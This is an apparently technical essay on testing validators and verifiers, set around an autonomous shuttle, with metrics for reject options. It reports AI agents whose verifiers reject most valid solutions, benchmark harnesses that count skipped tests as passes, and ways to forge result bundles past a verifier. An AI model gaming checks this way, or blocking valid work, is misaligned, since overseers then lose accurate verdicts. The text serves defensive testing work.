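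An advisory check needs a named recipient, a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody responds. That last rule is itself binding, because the system must eventually use the input or refuse it. Advisory checks are unsuitable for emergency braking, which leaves no time for a person to respond.

Advisory checks don't change values themselves, so a hidden repair happens only if a recipient corrects a value without recording it. They also can't block the system, but an attacker can still hide the one warning that matters by sending thousands of suspicious but harmless inputs.

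### What follows for different systems

If other software treats a component's "pass" as evidence, that component must be able to return something else. This follows from the arithmetic and holds for every kind of system. The answers to the other two questions depend on whether the system can wait, whether it can safely do nothing, and which mistake is worse.

| Situation | Should the verdict bind? | What should happen next | What remains uncertain |
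|---|---|---|---|
| An agent proposes an action that nobody can undo | Yes, before the action | Don't act, but let the agent continue with other work | How much legitimate work the check will block |
| A service processes separate items, such as flight plans | Yes, for that item | Set the item aside and continue | Whether the items are really independent |
| A controller needs an output in every cycle | Yes | Use a marked substitute from a ranked list | Whether a safe substitute always exists |
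| A vehicle loses the readings it needs to keep moving | Yes | Use a short prediction, then stop | Whether the place is safe to stop |
| Someone requests an emergency stop | Usually not | Stop, and flag the request | How often people will abuse it |
| A new check has unknown error rates | Not yet, if an established check protects the system | Record its verdicts and compare them with outcomes | How much data it takes to justify a change |

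One system may need several of these responses. The shuttle can refuse an unauthenticated message that cancels an obstacle, replace a missing gap with a short prediction, and obey a doubtful request for an emergency stop. Its designers can use the enforcement theorems to determine whether a monitor can enforce a given rule, assuming that the monitor sees every relevant event and the program can't tamper with it. The theorems don't show whether the rule is right or how serious each mistake would be. None of the studies here compares refusal, repair and advice on the same working system.

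## Testing that rejection works and measuring its cost

A validator may never reject a bad input in operation. Its rejection code may have a bug, an earlier component may remove the inputs it would reject, or the software may skip the check. From the outside, each case looks like a run of good inputs. Engineers therefore have to test that the validator can reject an input, and then measure how many good inputs it also rejects.

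### Zero violations in zero checks

A vacuous pass occurs when a validator accepts an input without the required examination. This usually happens because the program counts violations and passes the input if the count is zero, but the count is also zero if no checks ran. Similarly, in many programming languages, testing whether every item in an empty list is valid returns "true".

Suppose the depot tests the shuttle's validator each morning with 12 recorded bad readings, and the test passes if the validator accepts none of them. If the file of recordings fails to load, the validator receives no readings and therefore accepts none, so the test passes and the shuttle leaves the depot with an untested validator.

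The remedy is to count the completed checks as well and compare them with the number expected, here eight.

| Checks completed | Violations found | Verdict from violations alone | Verdict from both counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 8 | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| 6 | 0 | Pass | Undetermined |
| 0 | 0 | Pass | Undetermined |

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found similar faults in published tests for AI agents. They discarded 35 tasks from one benchmark because its software counted skipped tests as passes. On three tasks from another benchmark, a submission that changed nothing passed because of a parsing error and a rule that gave full credit for an empty set of tests.

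### Two weeks of green builds

*Silent Success*, also by Jeon, describes a vacuous pass in a release gate, an automated check that new software must pass before release. The gate tested a set of detectors for particular conditions in stored sensor readings.

In the run that Jeon examined, one of the databases wasn't ready, and every check that needed it ended in an error. The gate completed neither of its two checks for false alarms and only six of its eight checks for consistency, but it still passed. The only outward sign of trouble was the short running time of 48 seconds, which looked like good performance.

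The gate kept passing builds for about two weeks because a broken database produced a clean report. The setup step turned the database error into a warning, each affected check recorded that it had no result, and the next step left out those checks. Each of these steps was reasonable in itself. But one of the rules applied afterward counted violations only among checks that had returned a result, and the other tested whether a combined result was "false", which doesn't catch a missing result.

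The repair made four changes:

- The gate compares the number of completed checks with an expected number, which it calculates from the definitions of the checks. When someone adds a check, the expected number rises too.
- A third verdict, "unable to determine", blocks the release.
- The second rule passes only if the combined result is "true".
- Each part of the gate prints its completed and expected counts.

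The next build failed with six of eight checks complete, a result that had previously passed. After the developers fixed the underlying gaps, every expected check completed and the gate passed again.

An expected count helps only if the fault that lowers the actual count can't lower the expected one too. Jeon found this with a tool that scans files for confidential terms before they enter a shared repository. The tool dropped renamed files from its list before counting. When the only change was a renamed file, it passed without scanning anything, even though Jeon had already added a guard against that. The shuttle's expected number of readings should come from elapsed time, at 20 a second, not from a list of the messages that arrived.

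A full count also doesn't show how well a check works. Separate work on the same system found a detector that triggered by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. The detector ran every time, so the repaired gate would not flag it.

### Deleting refusals one at a time

A validator can complete every check and still contain refusals that no test has ever triggered. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) counted the untested refusals in a verifier that lets a stranger recheck headline figures offline from a bundle of result files. An outside engineer had defeated Hill's verifier by declaring 9,999 results instead of three and replacing the supporting file with the word "null". The verifier passed the bundle because it had nothing to recalculate and therefore found no mismatch.

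Hill adopted the engineer's fix and then found four more ways to forge a bundle. One was to capitalize severity labels. The verifier weighted each failed security test by its severity and gave unknown labels a weight of zero, so capitalizing the labels on three failed tests, such as changing "critical" to "Critical", reduced a vulnerability score from 0.45 to 0.

Hill looked for such weaknesses systematically using mutation testing, making a small deliberate change to a program and checking whether any of its tests fail. Each change removed one statement that refuses a bundle. If every test still passed, the tests would not have detected that refusal breaking.

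| Stage | Refusal statements | Deletions that the tests noticed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fixing the four forgeries | 112 | 37 | 0.330 |
| After fixing them | 119 | 39 | 0.328 |
| After adding a test for each unnoticed refusal | 119 | 112 | 0.941 |

At the start, Hill could delete 75 of the 112 refusals without any test failing. Fixing the known defects added seven refusals, and the tests covered two of them. The tests still covered 37 of the original 112, so the overall share covered barely changed.

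Hill already had 16 tampered bundles whose stated purpose was to prove that the verifier could refuse. On their own, these bundles detected only 10 of the 112 deletions. They could not have detected more than 16, because any one deletion lets a bundle through only if the deleted refusal is the only one the bundle triggers.

Hill acknowledges that the rise to 0.941 is partly by design, because a test written for one refusal will fail when that refusal is deleted. The score is more useful as a continuing check on new code. It later reached 1.000, then fell to 0.972 when a new feature added 12 refusals, some of them untested. A full run of 143 deletions took under six minutes, so a team could run one after every change.

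A perfect score doesn't mean the verifier is correct. The outside engineer later replaced a file in a bundle with a link to a file elsewhere on the computer, and the verifier accepted it. The verifier had no refusal for that case, so a test that works by deleting refusals couldn't reveal the gap.

The first score after the fixes was also perfect, but it was wrong because two tests were already failing before Hill's tool deleted anything. The test suite therefore failed every time, and the tool counted every deletion as detected. The tool now stops unless all the tests pass on the unmodified program.

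Both studies are single cases that their authors measured themselves. Jeon's system is anonymous and closed to outsiders, and Hill wrote the verifier, its tests and the tool that scored them. The studies show that broken checks can go unnoticed, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

### Testing one refusal

A test of a single refusal takes four steps:

1. Submit a valid input and require the validator to accept it.
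2. Corrupt one property and leave everything else valid.
3. Require a refusal for the expected reason.
4. Restore the property and require acceptance again.

The first step catches a validator that refuses everything, and the last catches one that gets stuck after a refusal. If the validator is designed to latch a fault, the test should meet the release condition before the last step.

Changing only one property takes some care. If the tester changes the shuttle's unit field from "m" to "ft" without recalculating the authentication tag, the validator will refuse the message because of the tag, and the test won't show whether the unit check works. Several of Hill's tests had this flaw at first. The restored reading also needs a new timestamp and sequence number, or the validator will correctly refuse it as a replay.

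Some tests for the shuttle, at a closing speed of 15 m/s, might look like this:

| Valid reading | Corrupted reading | Expected reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 150 m | Gap of 151 m | Out of range |
| 79 ms old | 81 ms old | Too old |
| Unit "m" | Unit "ft" | Wrong unit |
| Signed position "front radar" | Signed position "rear radar" | Wrong source |
| New sequence number | Repeated sequence number | Replay |

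Test values just inside and just outside a limit are especially useful because they reveal a limit that is slightly wrong. A gap of 900 m would fail the range check even if someone had set the maximum to 500 m by mistake, so testing with it would not expose the error.

An incident with Hill's tampered bundles shows why it matters to check the reason for each refusal. Under a common setting, downloading the files to a Windows computer changed their line endings, so their fingerprints no longer matched. The verifier then refused the valid bundle. It also refused all 20 of the tampered bundles that existed by then, so a test that looked only for refusals would have passed, even though the verifier no longer gave the intended reason for 14 of them.

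Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) provide a small example of targeted tests in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*. Their verifier accepts a stored record of messages between AI agents in different organizations only if the record passes every check the chosen policy requires. It rejected all 17 faulty cases in their main set. The prototype used synthetic healthcare workflows, and 17 chosen faults can't give a reliable error rate for faults nobody anticipated.

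### Unusual inputs and broken validators

The tests should also include valid but unusual inputs, because ordinary readings can't show whether the validator's rules are too strict. For example, the shuttle's validator has to accept a "no target" report on an empty road, the first message after a radar restarts, and a gap that drops from 60 m to 20 m because a pedestrian has stepped out.

Engineers should also check the test set itself. Yin and colleagues require theirs to catch three dummy verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the standard solution. Engineers can run equivalent dummies on the shuttle's tests. If the dummy that accepts only a typical reading passes every test, the set contains too few unusual inputs.

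A third group of tests breaks the validator. Testers can remove its list of keys, delay its clock signal, fill its memory or stop it halfway through a message. The validator should return "undetermined", and the planned fallback should follow. If the validator crashes and returns no verdict, the braking software should detect this and start the fallback.

These tests have to distinguish a crash from a refusal. One of Hill's early scripts printed that the verifier had refused all 16 tampered bundles, but the verifier had never started. The script treated any error code as a refusal. Submitting a valid input in the same run would have exposed the problem.

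### From the refusal to the brakes

A correct verdict has no effect if the braking software never acts on it. *Silent Success* describes a similar failure in LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to language models. Users could set how long LiteLLM kept stored answers. The program saved this setting but didn't use it when writing to one of its stores, so entries there expired after 60 seconds whatever the user had chosen. A test that checked only the saved setting would have passed.

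*Silent Success* connects such faults to a 1984 argument by Saltzer, Reed and Clark about computer networks. A sender usually wants to know whether the other side acted on a message, and confirmation that the message arrived doesn't establish this.

The shuttle test should therefore include the brakes. On a closed track, testers can corrupt the gap readings while the shuttle is moving and measure brake pressure and wheel speed. If the design allows 0.2 seconds between the decision to brake and the start of braking, the pressure has to rise within that time. They should repeat the test with the radar unplugged to check that the fallback doesn't depend on it. A simulator can cover many more cases, but it can't detect physical faults such as a loose brake connector.

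### Verifiers that refuse good work

Tests built around bad inputs favor strict validators, even one that rejects everything. Yin and colleagues measured excessive strictness in programs that AI agents wrote to verify other agents' work. Each agent received a task's instructions and had to write a verifier that could judge any possible solution. The researchers ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks, including some that were correct but unusual and some that were deliberate attempts to cheat.

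Across 19 models, the verifiers rejected 79.2 to 96.3 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best combined score in the main comparison, rejecting 94.6 percent of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4 percent of valid ones.

A low rate of successful attacks could be misleading. On tasks that involved changing a system's state, verifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol blocked every attack but accepted only 23 percent of the valid solutions.

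In detailed records for nine models, 88 to 96 percent of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Testing each verifier on one correct solution before using it would have exposed this fault.

In one banking task, an agent wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query the task allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent's own test solution didn't use the query, and the agent never saw a complete valid solution pass. In other cases the agent did see one pass, but tested only solutions that fitted its mistaken assumptions. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition in a verifier to a requirement of the task, then varying something the requirements allow.

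The study can't show how common each mistake is, because the researchers chose which verifiers to read closely based on their failures. Some agents used up their allotted test runs before finishing, so allowing more runs might help.

A validator can pass a test with no false rejections and still reject valid readings too often in use. If the shuttle's validator accepts 1,000 independent valid readings in a row, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its false-rejection rate is still about 0.3 percent. At 72,000 readings an hour, that rate would mean about 216 false rejections an hour.

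### Risk-coverage curves

For a model with a reject option, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage. To plot it, engineers sort the test cases by confidence, then calculate the error rate on the answered cases at each possible threshold.

The table extends the earlier example, in which the shuttle's model labels 1,000 images and gets 80 wrong.

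| Coverage | Predictions given | Errors among them | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1,000 | 80 | 8 percent | 8 percent |
| 80 percent | 800 | 16 | 2 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 500 | 4 | 0.8 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 100 | 2 | 2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 | 1 | 10 percent | 0.1 percent |

As coverage decreases, selective risk falls at first and then rises, because a few of the model's most confident predictions are wrong. Lowering coverage below 50 percent would make the shuttle's remaining predictions less reliable.

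Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, known as AURC, where a smaller area is better. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that this is the same as giving each error a weight of

−ln(1 − G),

where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. An error halfway up the ranking has a weight of 0.7. One that ranks above 99.9 percent of cases has a weight of 6.9. The weight grows so large because, at very low coverage, a single error is a large share of the few predictions given.

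This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose that, on 1,000 images, model A makes one error, on its most confident prediction, while model B makes nine, in the middle of its confidence ranking. The area is about 0.0075 for A and 0.0062 for B, so B looks better despite making more errors.

### The average risk of an undetected error

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose using the last column of the table instead, which they call generalised risk. It is the share of all cases that the model both answers and gets wrong. Averaging it over all levels of coverage gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. An error's weight is then G, which can't exceed 1. In the example, A scores about 0.001 and B about 0.0045, so A is better by this measure.

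When every error counts equally, AUGRC depends on two things. One is accuracy (acc), and the other is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. To see how they combine, pick two cases at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first case is wrong and still above the threshold. This can happen in two ways:

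- The first is wrong and the second is right, which has probability (1 − acc) × acc. The wrong one then has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.
- Both are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)². The first then has the higher confidence half the time.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

| Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.5 (random confidence scores) | 0.050 |
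| 90 percent | 0.9 | 0.014 |
| 90 percent | 0.95 | 0.0095 |
| 90 percent | 1 (perfect ranking) | 0.005 |
| 95 percent | 0.9 | 0.006 |

At 90 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9, halving the number of errors helps more than halving the number of ranking mistakes. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of them.

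Both areas average over a range of thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. A shuttle runs at one threshold, and if that gave a coverage of 40 percent, model B would make no errors on the inputs it accepted, while model A would still make its one. Traub and colleagues therefore recommend using an area to compare methods during development and selective risk at the chosen threshold to judge a system in use. Zhou and colleagues show that estimates of AURC from small test sets are generally biased, although the bias disappears as the test set grows.

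### What to record in operation

Test results describe the inputs that engineers thought to include, so a system also needs records of how its validator behaves in use. For each decision, a useful log contains:

- an identifier or hash of the input, its source, and the times of measurement, checking and use;
- the versions of the validator, the input contract and the model;
- the number of checks expected and completed, with the verdict and reason for each;
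- the confidence score and threshold, if a model was involved;
- the response, including any substitute value;
- what the actuator did, and what later evidence showed about the input.

The shuttle can store every gap message, since 20 messages a second at 64 bytes each take up only about 4.6 MB an hour per sensor. Camera images take far more space, so it might keep only the rejected ones and a random sample of the rest.

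Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record of the work behind each change an AI agent makes to software. The record can list the requested model separately from the model that ran, and it must name an accountable person. A missing or unverifiable record blocks the release. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company, and report no results from using the design.

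### When the rejection rate falls to zero

*Silent Success* distinguishes three reasons why a check may show no refusals:

- The check ran and every input met the condition.
- No possible input can violate the condition, for example because an earlier component already removes such inputs.
- The check didn't run.

A count of completed checks rules out the third, and trying to construct an input that violates the condition can test for the second. The order of the checks also matters. Jeon at first misread a table in which all the refusals came from the first of four checks. Inputs that failed the first check never reached the others, so the later checks' zero counts didn't show whether they would have accepted those inputs.

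A period with no rejections is more suspicious when rejections are usually frequent. The shuttle's three-sigma limit should produce about 194 false rejections an hour, or 3.2 a minute, even when the radar works perfectly. If errors are independent, a minute without any rejections will occur by chance about twice an hour. Five minutes without any would occur only about once in 10 million such periods, so the system should raise an alarm. If errors cluster, periods without rejections are more common, so the alarm should wait longer.

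If a check normally rejects one input a month, a week without rejections doesn't show whether it still works. Engineers can test it by submitting known bad inputs at regular intervals, for example while the shuttle is braked at the depot. The shuttle's test messages carry a mark that keeps them out of live decisions, so the validator might reject one because of the mark, without running the check being tested. The test has to bypass the rule that rejects marked messages and confirm that the check itself caused the rejection.

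### When the rate jumps

A sudden rise in the rejection rate may mean that more inputs are bad or that the validator has started rejecting good ones. The rate alone is often not enough to tell which. The table starts from the earlier example, in which 1 percent of 10,000 inputs are bad and the check rejects 90 percent of the bad inputs and 1 percent of the good ones.

| What changed | Rejections | Share of rejections that are correct | Bad inputs accepted |
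|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 189 | 48 percent | 10 |
| Twice as many bad inputs | 278 | 65 percent | 20 |
| Twice the false-rejection rate | 288 | 31 percent | 10 |
| The check catches only half of the bad inputs | 149 | 34 percent | 50 |

The second and third rows have almost the same number of rejections but call for different responses. If more inputs are bad, someone should investigate their source. If the false-rejection rate has doubled, the fault may be in the validator or its contract. Reviewing 100 of the rejected inputs would usually be enough to tell 65 percent from 31 percent.

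Engineers can narrow down the cause of a rise in rejections by grouping them by reason, source and software version. A rise in "too old" rejections from every sensor at once suggests a clock fault, while a rise in "wrong unit" rejections from one radar suggests that a part was replaced. If the rise began with an update, engineers can run the same saved inputs through the old and new versions and compare the results.

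### Why accepted cases need sampling too

In the last row of the table, the check has become much worse, and the number of bad inputs it accepts has risen from 10 to 50. The number of rejections has fallen, so an operator who watches only the rejection rate might take this for an improvement. Reviewing rejected inputs wouldn't be enough to identify the problem either, because a smaller share of correct rejections could also mean that fewer bad inputs were arriving. The operator would need to review accepted inputs as well.

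A random sample of accepted inputs can reveal the increase in bad ones. In a sample of 1,000, a reviewer would expect to find about one bad input before the change and five after it. The chance of finding none would be 36 percent before the change and 0.6 percent after it.

Reviewers can find more errors for the same effort by concentrating on doubtful cases. For instance, they might review the 500 accepted inputs closest to the threshold and a random 500 of the other 9,311. Each error in the random sample then counts as about 19 in the estimated total. The random sample is still needed because the inputs far from the threshold include errors the system made with high confidence.

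The shuttle can use later measurements to check many of the readings it accepted or rejected. Once it has stopped in front of a stationary obstacle, it can measure the remaining gap accurately, use the distance its wheels have travelled to work out the earlier gaps, and compare the original readings with them. This doesn't work for an obstacle that moved away, or for a proposed action that the validator blocked, since nobody can observe what the action would have done. People have to judge a sample of those cases, preferably before seeing the validator's decision.
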